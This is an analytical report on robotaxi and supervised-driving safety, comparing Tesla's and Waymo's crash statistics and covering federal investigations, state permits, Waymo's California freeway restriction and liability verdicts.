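Electrek counted 14 crashes in Austin in Tesla's reports up to mid-January 2026 and estimated that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles by then, which works out to 17.5 crashes per million miles. The IIHS sample contains 372 crashes of driverless Waymos on public roads in 50 million miles, or about 7.4 per million. Waymo reported those crashes under the older rule, which covered even slight contact, so the gap would probably be wider if both companies had reported under the same rule.

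Tesla's crash rate is uncertain because it is based on only 14 crashes and Electrek's estimate of the mileage. Chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 10 to 29 crashes per million miles. The IIHS researchers also excluded crashes in car parks and on driveways, which Electrek's count may include.

Tesla's rate of 17.5 also isn't directly comparable with the human rate of 4.06, because it includes crashes that most people would never report. If 22% of Tesla's crashes were reportable, as in the IIHS sample, its rate would be about 3.9 per million, about the same as the human rate. The true share could be higher, since the newer rule already leaves out the slightest contacts.

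Judging a robotaxi's role in a crash requires an account of what happened. Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold the written accounts in its early crash reports as confidential business information. Without them, a reader can't tell whether a Tesla hit a parked car or another driver hit a stationary Tesla. Other companies also black out parts of their accounts, but Waymo left enough visible for the IIHS to judge nearly every crash.

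A safety monitor was also in the car for almost all those early miles and may have prevented some crashes, so a crash rate no better than the human average would be a poor result.

It is also an old one. Tesla has since removed most of its monitors in Texas and Florida and changed its software. By the end of September 2026, its cars had covered nearly two million miles without a monitor, which is enough for a first test. By Waymo's benchmark for Austin, human drivers would have had six or seven injury crashes over that distance, and cars as good as Waymo's would have had one. If the ten million miles Tesla announced in December were all driverless, human drivers would have had about 32 injury crashes over that distance and cars as good as Waymo's about five.

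Tesla could settle much of the argument over the safety of its driverless cars by publishing their unsupervised miles by city and month, along with accounts of their crashes. Until it does, its growing mileage shows that the cars can work without a monitor, but not how often they crash.

No national rule requires companies to publish their mileage, and only Waymo releases enough of it for the IIHS to calculate a crash rate. Zoox, for example, appears in the crash data but not in the comparison with human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* quotes Teoh as saying that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring" of a large expansion.

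### Why deaths take so many miles

Deaths matter most, but they are too rare to measure quickly. In the mid-2010s, Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose a driverless fleet were exactly as dangerous as that. The chance that it would drive *N* miles without a death is:

> Chance of no deaths = e^(−1.09 × *N* ÷ 100 million)

A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have a 34% chance of driving 100 million miles without a death, so a company that did this would have only weak evidence that its cars are safe. The chance falls to 5% at about 275 million miles. A company would need to drive that far without a death to claim, with the usual 95% confidence, that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers.

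A fleet that has had one death would need to drive about 435 million miles to show that it is as safe as human drivers. Showing that it is 20% safer would take several billion miles, because chance can easily produce a small difference between the rates of rare events.

Waymo's cars have driven almost 275 million miles and have been involved in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a person in another car. Waymo didn't cause the crash, but a comparison that ignores fault has to include it.

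The 275 million figure also depends on the benchmark. The IIHS counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in Waymo's areas, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. That is twice the national figure, partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. If Waymos had been in only one, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a 2% chance of doing as well. With two, the chance would be 6%, just above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance.

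Waymo says it doesn't have enough miles to judge deaths separately, so it groups them with serious injuries. Its cars were in about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. Even allowing for the uncertainty in such a small count, the reduction is probably at least 85%.

Waymo has also simulated how its software would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results make it likely that Waymo's cars also prevent deaths, though this kind of simulation can only test crashes that human drivers have already had.

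Waymo was adding about six million miles a week in late November 2026, and at that pace it would drive another 275 million in under a year. Tesla would need more than three years at its early-December pace of about 1.6 million miles a week.

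## What the safety figures for supervised driving measure

Supervised driving provides plenty of miles for measuring crash rates. In the third quarter of 2025, Tesla's customers drove 14.1 million miles a day on FSD, its supervised system, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Safety Report* (2025). At that rate, they would cover 275 million miles in under three weeks. But a person was responsible for watching the road the whole time, so the crash rate measures how safely the person and the software drove together.

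Tesla's own filing for European approval of FSD, *Article 39*, attributes the low crash rates partly to "the driver's ability to take over control". Yet in November 2025 Elon Musk told shareholders that, after looking closely at the safety statistics, Tesla would let drivers "text and drive, essentially" within a month or two, which it still had not done six months later.

Tesla reports one major collision every 5.3 million miles on FSD, but that figure is for supervised driving and wouldn't apply to a driver who is texting. If attentive drivers prevent nine out of ten crashes that the software would otherwise have, the same cars would crash every 530,000 miles without them, which is more often than the average American vehicle in Tesla's comparison. Nobody outside Tesla knows what share of crashes drivers actually prevent.

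### What Tesla counts

Tesla publishes the average distance between major collisions for four groups of vehicles. The 2026 figures below come from Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* and Electrek.

| Vehicles | Miles per major collision | Compared with the US average |
|---|---|---|
| All American vehicles | 660,000 | 1 |
| Teslas without active safety features, driven by hand | 855,000 | 1.3 times as far |
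| Teslas with active safety features, driven by hand | 2.2 million | 3.3 times as far |
| Teslas on FSD | 5.3 million | 8 times as far |

By late November, Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company.

Only the last step in the table involves FSD. Active safety features include automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings, and the Teslas without them date from before 2014. Those features account for a 2.6-fold difference, larger than the 2.4-fold difference between a modern Tesla driven by hand and one on FSD. Most carmakers now fit similar features. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8, so Tesla's advantage in a comparison between them comes mostly from having newer cars.

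The table's figures for Tesla's cars and for the national average also count different crashes. For its own cars, Tesla counts a major collision when an airbag or another single-use restraint goes off, regardless of fault. Its national average comes from a federal sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow. A car with a bent wheel may need a tow even if its airbags never opened.

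Reuters examined this mismatch in an investigation published on May 28, 2026 (reprinted in full in Carrier Management, 2026). Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, redid the comparison using only airbag crashes on both sides. Tesla was then claiming that its cars went ten times farther between crashes with driver assistance on, but Benedetti found they went about three times farther. Tesla could have made the same comparison, because the federal sample already recorded which crashes set off airbags.

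If that correction holds for the newer figures, the average American vehicle goes about two million miles between airbag crashes, and FSD's advantage falls from eight times to a little under three. A modern Tesla driven by hand would then do only slightly better than average. That would be surprising for such new cars, but it is consistent with *New Tesla FSD safety data*, in which Koopman calls Tesla's insurance record for injury claims lacklustre.

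Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was active within five seconds before impact, while the federal rule uses thirty seconds. Tesla says five seconds allows for the time a driver needs to spot a hazard and take over, but Koopman replies that a surprised driver can need much longer. A crash that falls just outside the cut-off is counted as manual driving, which lowers FSD's crash rate and raises the rate Tesla compares it with.

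Some of the worst crashes may be missing from Tesla's figures. Tesla's cars report crashes automatically, and Koopman knows of several fatal ones in which, according to Tesla, the car was too badly damaged to send data. Tesla gives no separate figure for deaths.

### How a system that does nothing can look safer

Tesla's European filing breaks down its North American crashes from January to October 2025 by road type, so readers can test how much the choice of road matters.

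| Type of road | Major collisions per million miles, driven by hand | Share of miles driven by hand | Share of FSD miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.213 | 45.7% | 63.1% |
| Main through road | 0.459 | 10.0% | 10.5% |
| Busy local street | 0.760 | 33.0% | 22.1% |
| Quiet local street | 0.999 | 11.3% | 4.3% |

Suppose a button lights a small lamp on the dashboard and does nothing else. Drivers press it on the same mix of roads where they now use FSD, and they crash exactly as often as before on each type of road.

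> All driving by hand: 0.457 × 0.213 + 0.100 × 0.459 + 0.330 × 0.760 + 0.113 × 0.999 = 0.51 major collisions per million miles
>
> Driving with the lamp on: 0.631 × 0.213 + 0.105 × 0.459 + 0.221 × 0.760 + 0.043 × 0.999 = 0.39

The lamp's maker could truthfully advertise 22% fewer major collisions. If drivers used the lamp only on highways, the figure would be 58%.

FSD had 382 major collisions in 1.91 billion miles, or 0.20 per million miles. That is 61% below the rate for all manual driving, and 49% below it after adjusting for the mix of roads. Halving serious crashes would still be a very good result.

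The remaining difference in safety may not all be due to FSD, because drivers choose when to use the system. Tesla acknowledges in the filing that it can't adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or how difficult the driving was. People who pay for FSD may also be more careful drivers or live where the roads are better. Factors unrelated to FSD could explain the whole difference only if they made driving by hand twice as dangerous as driving with FSD on the same type of road. That seems like a lot, but Tesla's data can't rule it out.

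A randomised trial could test whether access to FSD changes how often drivers crash. Tesla could ask for volunteers among its 1.74 million paying users, switch FSD off for each of them on random days, and compare all their crashes on days with and without access to it. The trial would still test the driver and the software together, but the drivers and their cars would be the same in both groups.

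Motorhead reports that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. At FSD's 2025 crash rates, that shift would raise the overall crash rate by about 7% even if the software stayed the same.

Motorhead also counts 950 crashes with airbag deployments in federal reports on Tesla's driver assistance from January to September 2026, and says crashes grew faster than miles driven. Highway crashes rose by 160% in a year, an increase that a shift towards city driving can't explain. Some of the 950 crashes may have involved Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, so the count can't be used to calculate a crash rate for FSD alone.

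### What Tesla has changed, and its reply

Until autumn 2025, Tesla combined its crash figures for FSD with those for Autopilot, which it designed for highways. Its last report under that method gave one crash per 6.36 million miles with either system on, compared with one per 702,000 miles nationally. Highway miles are the safest, so including Autopilot improved the combined figure.

In November 2025 Tesla dropped Autopilot from its safety figures and separated highways from other roads. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) reported the first results, 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion North American miles. Tesla said this was seven times fewer than for manually driven vehicles. The new method is fairer, but it still compares crashes in which airbags deployed with crashes in which a vehicle was towed.

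The separate national figures for highways and other roads are also less reliable than they look. The federal data don't divide crashes in the way Tesla needs, so Tesla split the national average in the proportions it sees among its own manually driven cars.

Tesla defends the national comparison by saying that other federal sources fit worse, because one consists mostly of crashes that only damaged property and another covers only deaths. Tesla adds that many crashes never get reported to the police, so the true national rate is higher than the official one. This is a fair point about scrapes, but drivers probably report most crashes that need a tow truck. Neither argument explains why Tesla didn't use the airbag crashes in the sample it chose.

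Tesla's better argument is that the comparison with its own cars is the most direct one and also favours FSD. Tesla spent several months checking those crash counts, including which mode each car was in, with the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW. This comparison deserves more weight than the headline figure. It supports a claim of about half as many serious crashes, but Tesla still advertises nine times fewer.

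Tesla has much less evidence from Europe. Its test fleet drove 793,000 miles on FSD in eight countries, according to EVWire, and Tesla reports no collisions caused by the system. But at the North American rate, manually driven Teslas would average less than one major collision over that distance.

### What insurers have found

The IIHS, an insurers' institute, found little evidence that supervised driving prevents crashes (IIHS, 2024), although its study of driverless fleets favoured Waymo. The institute's president, David Harkey, called supervised driving "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

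The study behind that remark, *Convenience or safety system?*, shows how easily a drop in crashes can be wrongly attributed to a supervised system. Nissan Rogues with ProPilot Assist, which steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, had 26% fewer rear-end crashes on limited-access highways than Rogues with automatic emergency braking alone. But they had 43% fewer on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would rarely switch the system on. ProPilot can't prevent crashes while it is off, so something else about those cars or their owners must explain much of the difference. The cars with ProPilot generally had better headlights, which may be one reason.

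These findings don't show whether FSD prevents crashes. ProPilot and the BMW systems that the institute also studied are older and simpler, and mostly help on highways. FSD stops for red lights and turns at junctions, so it could prevent crashes that those systems can't. But to study FSD, independent researchers would need to know when each car had the system on, and Tesla holds that information.

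GM provides less data for comparison. It claims that no reported crashes have been attributed to Super Cruise in 700 million hands-free miles, but that claim doesn't include the number of crashes that happened with the system on. If cars using Super Cruise had airbag crashes at the same rate as manually driven Teslas on highways, they would have had about 150 in that distance. Most would be the fault of one of the drivers, and GM's claim would still be true.

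There is a little direct evidence for Super Cruise. In a 2023 field study, LeBlanc and colleagues found that Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with the system on than when driving themselves in similar conditions. Hard braking is a sign of close calls, but only an indirect measure of crashes.

Supervised driving also depends on how well the car keeps its driver alert. IIHS first rated these safeguards in 2024 and found that many systems didn't adequately check whether the driver was watching the road (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*).

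### What federal investigators are examining

NHTSA had four open investigations into FSD and Autopilot in May 2026. The agency was looking for specific defects, which a system can have even if its average safety record is good. For example, a car that avoids many ordinary crashes could still fail dangerously in fog.

The most advanced investigation concerns poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare. FSD is meant to detect when its cameras can't see well and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it warned the driver only immediately before impact or not at all. Tesla told the agency that its improved warning software might have made a difference in three of the nine.

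On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded this investigation to an engineering analysis, a required step before it can seek a recall. The analysis covers 3.2 million cars (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*).

NHTSA opened another investigation in October 2025, covering about 2.9 million Teslas and how they respond to traffic signals and stop signs, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*. The investigation includes dozens of cases in which cars using FSD went through red lights or turned into oncoming traffic.

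NHTSA is also investigating how Tesla reports crashes, which is directly relevant to the safety figures. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led it to under-report crashes. Tesla reported the fatal crash in the visibility investigation seven months after it happened.

The fourth investigation is into whether Tesla's 2023 recall of Autopilot did enough to keep drivers attentive. In the investigation that led to that recall, NHTSA had enough data on 109 crashes to work out when an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. In 59 of them, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, which gave the drivers time to act, but the system had not kept them engaged enough to do so.

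In June 2026 NHTSA began examining a crash in the Houston area in which a Tesla Model 3 hit a house and killed a resident (TechSpot, *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home*, 2026). The driver told deputies he had been using driver assistance. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted 236 reported Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July, four of them fatal, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added three more fatal crashes in November. These totals grow as more people use the systems, and they don't show whether the software caused a crash.

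The public crash record has also become less complete. Since a 2025 rule change, companies no longer have to report a supervised car's crash that required a tow if no one was hurt or killed and no airbag went off, according to Carrier Management (2025). Tesla bases its national average on towed crashes, so outsiders can't count Tesla's own crashes the same way. Tesla also asks the agency to redact much of what it does report.

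### Doubts inside Tesla

Reuters also interviewed a former self-driving engineer and nine former Tesla data labellers, who watched video from customers' cars and marked good and bad driving to train the software. Seven of the labellers said they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them. They described clips of cars failing to stop for school buses or pull over for emergency vehicles, and of drivers taking over at the last second when the software missed someone in a crosswalk.

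Screens in their office showed the number of miles between driver interventions. One labeller said the figure "would go up and down like the stock market" rather than improve steadily. Four of the former employees said staff had worked long hours on specific routes and hazards before Tesla's public events, and that Tesla couldn't do this everywhere.

Part of the labellers' job was to look at failures, so they saw many more of them than an ordinary owner would, and they can't say how often FSD fails per mile. Reuters didn't see the videos, and later versions may have fixed some of the problems. But one former employee described a project to deal with sunlight obscuring the cameras, which is also a concern in NHTSA's visibility investigation, and Waymo's cars have had trouble with school buses too. Tesla didn't respond to detailed questions from Reuters.

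### Who gains from the number

Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors in July 2025 that "A car on FSD being 10x safer" would help to sell it. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page, however, tells drivers that they are responsible for the car's speed and control whether or not the system is on. Tesla can therefore promote the system with crashes that the driver and the software avoid together, while leaving the driver responsible for any that still happen.

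Any company that sells supervised driving has a reason to prefer a broad per-mile comparison, because easy highway miles and drivers who take over in time both improve the average. A favorable figure could also encourage owners to pay less attention, which would make the figure less accurate.

Nobody has yet made Tesla change the claim. NHTSA referred Reuters' questions about it to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising. The commission has taken no enforcement action against Tesla. In June, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter telling NHTSA that Tesla appeared to have used "misleading and incomplete safety statistics" to promote FSD.

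Uber and Lyft sell rides in cars that other companies have made driverless. They can check that a developer has its permits and insurance, and can read its crash reports, but they depend on the developer for its mileage and test results. Uber seems to leave most safety decisions to its partners. For example, it took driverless cars off the app during winter storms at their request.

Unlike the public, a ride-hailing platform could require developers to publish their driverless miles and crashes, as Waymo already does, before it lists their cars. Riders could then compare the records of Zoox and Motional before a car arrived.

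## What decides when each approach reaches the public: permits, liability and the power to stop the cars

An American carmaker can start selling a supervised system without getting the software approved by the government, because the law treats the person in the driver's seat as the driver. A company usually needs the state's permission to carry passengers with that seat empty, and may need it again to cover a wider area. GM could therefore start selling Super Cruise nationwide in 2017, while Waymo has opened one metropolitan area at a time.

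| Approach | What it needs before the American public can use it | Who is responsible for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised feature, such as Tesla's FSD | The maker's own certification of the car | The driver |
| Eyes-off feature, such as GM's planned system | A new vehicle with backup brakes and steering, and a permit in some states | The maker, at least partly, while the system drives |
| Robotaxi with a steering wheel, such as Waymo's | State permission and testing in each area | The company |
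| Robotaxi without controls, such as Zoox's | The same, plus a federal exemption or the maker's certification that it doesn't need one | The company |
| Rides on a platform, such as Uber | The platform's usual licence, and a partner whose cars have permission | Mostly the partner, depending on the contract |

An eyes-off feature also requires a new car model, because a software update can't add a second braking system. The maker has to design that system in years before the model goes on sale. Some states then require their own approval of the feature. In June 2023, California gave Mercedes a deployment permit for Drive Pilot, the same kind of permit that Waymo holds.

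American law lets companies sell supervised driving systems without prior approval, but European regulators approve a car's systems before sale. Tesla was therefore still waiting for the Dutch vehicle authority's approval long after Americans could buy the same feature.

American states have some indirect power over supervised systems. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". A judge agreed in December 2025 and recommended a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars. Tesla changed its marketing, and the DMV dropped the suspension in February 2026. The case was about the names Tesla used, and the DMV had no permit it could withdraw because of how the system drove.

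### California's permits

California has one of the longest approval processes. The DMV first gives a developer a permit to test with a trained driver at the wheel. The developer then needs a second permit to test without one, and a third to deploy the cars to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride-hailing, decides separately whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. Nuro has permission for driverless tests but not yet for the paid rides that Uber plans to sell.

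The approvals cover a particular area, so a developer that wants to expand has to go back to both agencies. In November 2025, the DMV expanded Waymo's approved area to include the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento, and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. The commission approved the same area on August 14, 2026 (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*).

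The permit probably determined when service opened in San Diego, where the first public riders got in about two and a half weeks after the commission's decision. Sacramento was approved on the same day, before Waymo was ready to open there. The company was still testing its technology in the city and named no opening date.

Texas required no permit until 2026. A company must now get an authorisation by attesting that its cars are insured, can obey traffic law and can reach a safe stop if the system fails. Texas also bars its cities from adding rules. The difference from California's rules helps explain why Tesla removed its safety monitors in Austin first, while its Bay Area cars still have an employee at the wheel.

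### Places that have not opened

Some places still keep driverless taxis out. New York State requires a person behind the wheel. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting robotaxis carry paying passengers outside New York City, then withdrew the plan a month later because it lacked support in the legislature. Waymo had hoped to open in Washington, D.C., in 2026, but the city allowed only testing with a person in the car, and it was not among Waymo's 15 areas that autumn.

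New Jersey has considered a three-year pilot, and Uber and Waymo wanted different rules for it. Uber proposed that human drivers provide at least 85% of trips on any platform that offers robotaxis, according to IT之家's *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. Waymo backed high licence fees for new operators.

Under Uber's rule, a platform with 850 human-driven trips a day could add 150 robotaxi trips. Waymo's own app has no human drivers, so it could offer no robotaxi trips. Waymo would have to put its cars on an app such as Uber's, an arrangement it is trying to loosen in Austin and Atlanta.

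Waymo's fee would hurt the small developers that Uber needs as alternatives to Waymo. A hypothetical $5 million licence would equal about 0.02% of the money Waymo raised in 2026 and about 2.5% of the $203 million funding round Nuro closed in 2025.

Neither Uber's quota nor Waymo's rule would test whether a car drives safely, and each would cost its sponsor much less than its rival. Both companies could still cite reasonable aims. Uber could say that its quota protects drivers' incomes during the pilot, and Waymo could say that the state needs money to supervise the cars.

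### Cars without a steering wheel

Federal vehicle standards are written for cars driven by humans. The brake standard, for example, requires a foot pedal to work the main brakes. A robotaxi built without a pedal therefore needs an exemption, a change to the standard, or a legal argument that the standard doesn't apply.

NHTSA has started to change the standards but has not finished. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the pedal requirement for cars that no human will ever drive, while keeping the stopping-distance tests, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*. On July 9 the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, told CNBC that requiring manual controls in such cars "doesn't make any sense", as Transport Topics' *NHTSA considers ending steering wheel mandate for robotaxis* reported. The pedal requirement was still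 in force when he spoke.

On July 30 NHTSA gave Zoox the first exemption for a commercial passenger robotaxi with no manual controls. It covers eight standards and lasts until July 31, 2028. Zoox's first public rides were free because its earlier exemption allowed only non-commercial use, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Zoox could now charge fares wherever state and local authorities agreed, ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reported.

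An applicant can ask for this kind of exemption on four grounds. Zoox used one of them, persuading NHTSA that its vehicle is as safe overall as one that meets every standard. NHTSA used to attach either no conditions or one fixed set to an exemption. It now issues an operating authorisation that it can widen or tighten as the technology changes, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

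Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* lists demanding conditions for Zoox, including trained remote assistants on duty at all times, no driving in bad weather, and no children under eight travelling alone. Zoox must report every month on events such as lane departures and traffic citations. NHTSA can also order every Zoox vehicle to stop if it finds an imminent safety risk.

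The exemption allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Even if Zoox built all 5,000, it would have only slightly more cars than Waymo has now.

#### What July did for the Cybercab

Nothing in July's package cleared the Cybercab. Tesla certified that the car meets every applicable standard instead of waiting for an exemption. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), which summarizes the agency's audit, lists as one question how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards are "inapplicable to the Cybercab".

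NHTSA has proposed removing the pedal requirement, which would hardly be necessary if the requirement didn't already apply to cars without pedals. This weakens one argument Tesla could make, that a rule about how a pedal works doesn't apply to a car without one. Tesla may have a better argument that outsiders can't see. It answered the agency's 21 questions, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of its answers contains no information.

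If Tesla lost the argument, July's changes might allow it an exemption. A new interim rule lets NHTSA exempt vehicles that a company has already built, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. But the law caps these exemptions at 2,500 vehicles a year, a small fraction of what Tesla's factory can make. An exemption might cover the Cybercabs registered so far, but the cap would prevent Tesla from building them in large numbers as planned.

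By certifying its own car, Tesla also avoided the conditions that Zoox accepted. It doesn't have to send NHTSA monthly reports as Zoox does, and there is no equivalent order ready to stop its whole fleet. Tesla got its car to the public sooner this way, but it risks a much more expensive correction later.

### No national driving test

None of these standards measures how well a car drives itself. NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for the first standards that would, so a finished one is unlikely before 2029. Holland & Knight (2026) describe this work as an attempt to replace the patchwork of state rules with a national framework. NHTSA has also withdrawn AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme of federal oversight for self-driving cars, according to Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

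Congress could move faster, but by August 2026 its efforts appeared to have stalled, according to Baker Donelson. A House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would raise the exemption limit from 2,500 vehicles a year to 90,000 and stop states from setting their own performance rules. The higher limit would help Tesla and Zoox more than Waymo, whose cars have steering wheels. A separate House draft from May would require makers of self-driving trucks to document that their vehicles are at least as safe as human-driven ones, but it does not cover robotaxis.

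So for now the states decide who may operate, and a developer that has satisfied one state has to start again in the next.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

A state can also take away a permit it has granted. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. The following spring, several of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide in May. In June it recalled more than 3,800 cars because they might enter closed construction zones at speed, according to Dent's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (2026). It changed the software and began gradually restoring the rides in late July.

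Closed-lane incidents continued despite the changes. Rivers reports eight more between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. On November 5, three Waymos "entered an active construction closure" on U.S. Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

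On November 11, the DMV restricted Waymo's deployment permit to keep its driverless cars off California's freeways (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and pointed to the workers inside freeway closures.

Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt and that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Both claims are true, but the DMV's decision was still reasonable. A low average crash rate can hide a specific danger, here to people working on a freeway, and 11 entries without a collision are too few to be reassuring. Waymo had also already had one chance to fix the problem.

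The order covers only California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other areas that had them. Waymo would have had trouble explaining why software that missed a closed lane near San Francisco could be trusted in Phoenix. It still tests on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

On November 20 Waymo announced two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand, and Waymo had corrected that software before it filed the notice. The other, which concerns closed freeway lanes, still had no final repair at the end of November. For now Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways, much as it limited where they could go earlier in the year after a recall over flooded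 roads.

California's restriction has no end date. It stays until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Sataua reports that Waymo must show its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo could legally return to freeways in Texas or Arizona sooner, but the same problems there could damage its reputation.

### Stopping a fleet and correcting customers' cars

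California acted six days after the Route 101 incident, while NHTSA's investigation into FSD in poor visibility took 17 months just to reach an engineering analysis.

The DMV could move quickly because it controls Waymo's permit, so Waymo has to convince the agency that its cars are safe. For a supervised system, NHTSA must show that cars already on the road have a defect, and the manufacturer can contest that. The resulting delay is easier to defend when an attentive driver can catch the system's mistakes, but much harder when the complaint is that the system lets drivers stop paying attention.

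Tesla can update its customers' cars over the internet, much as Waymo updates its own. In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because FSD could, among other things, roll through stop signs, and it fixed them with an update. In December 2023, it recalled two million cars to add more warnings to Autopilot. NHTSA later noted that owners had to opt in to part of that second fix and could easily reverse it, a problem Waymo doesn't have because it owns its cars.

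Tesla could also switch FSD off. Owners of ordinary Teslas could still drive their cars, but those who had paid for FSD, some of them thousands of dollars in advance, would want their money back. Cybercab owners would be left with a car they couldn't move.

Stopping driverless cars can also be dangerous if they stop in traffic. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymos halted at dark traffic lights and blocked junctions until the company suspended service. If NHTSA ever orders every Zoox to stop at rush hour, the cars could block roads in the same way unless they pull over first.

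### Who pays after a crash

A person injured in a robotaxi crash has an obvious company to claim against, because the same business usually supplies the driving system and owns the car. Cruise reportedly agreed to pay between $8 million and $12 million to the pedestrian its car dragged in 2023, although a car driven by a human had thrown her into its path. A passenger who booked through Uber could also try to claim against Uber. Contracts between platforms and developers determine which of them ultimately pays, but the companies keep those terms private.

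Having a safety monitor in the car complicates liability. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, Uber settled with her family, and prosecutors decided not to charge the company. They charged its safety monitor, Rafaela Vasquez, who was at the wheel. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

#### The Mercedes promise

Mercedes said it would accept responsibility for crashes that Drive Pilot caused while it was driving. A carmaker selling an eyes-off system can hardly refuse, since it has told drivers they can look away. But a driver who ignored a request to take over could still be to blame, and so could the driver of the other car.

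In Germany a car's registered keeper is liable for harm the car causes, even if the keeper made no mistake. The keeper's insurer therefore pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. In most American states the victim has to show who was at fault, so a manufacturer's promise to accept liability is worth more there.

Mercedes also made that promise mostly for slow traffic. Crashes are more serious at the highway speeds GM is planning for, so the same promise would cost GM more, and GM would have to include that cost in the price of the feature.

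#### The Florida verdict

With supervised driving, the maker's position is that the driver pays. A federal jury in Miami accepted only part of that in August 2025.

The case came from a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

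Tesla argued that McGee was entirely to blame. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control, and he admitted he had looked away. The victims' lawyers replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, had done too little to keep them paying attention, and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

The jury put 67% of the blame on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla's total of about $243 million is roughly what 205,000 FSD subscribers pay in a year.

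Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside. An appeal could reduce the award or overturn it, and Tesla had won two earlier Autopilot trials in California in 2023, so one verdict doesn't establish that carmakers will usually share the blame. Most of the award was punitive damages for Tesla's own conduct, and a company with stricter driver monitoring and more careful advertising might have paid far less.

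Even so, the verdict matters for Tesla's plan to let customers stop watching the road. McGee bore two-thirds of the blame because he was supposed to be driving. If a customer's car crashes while driving itself with Tesla's permission, Tesla will have no driver to share the blame with.
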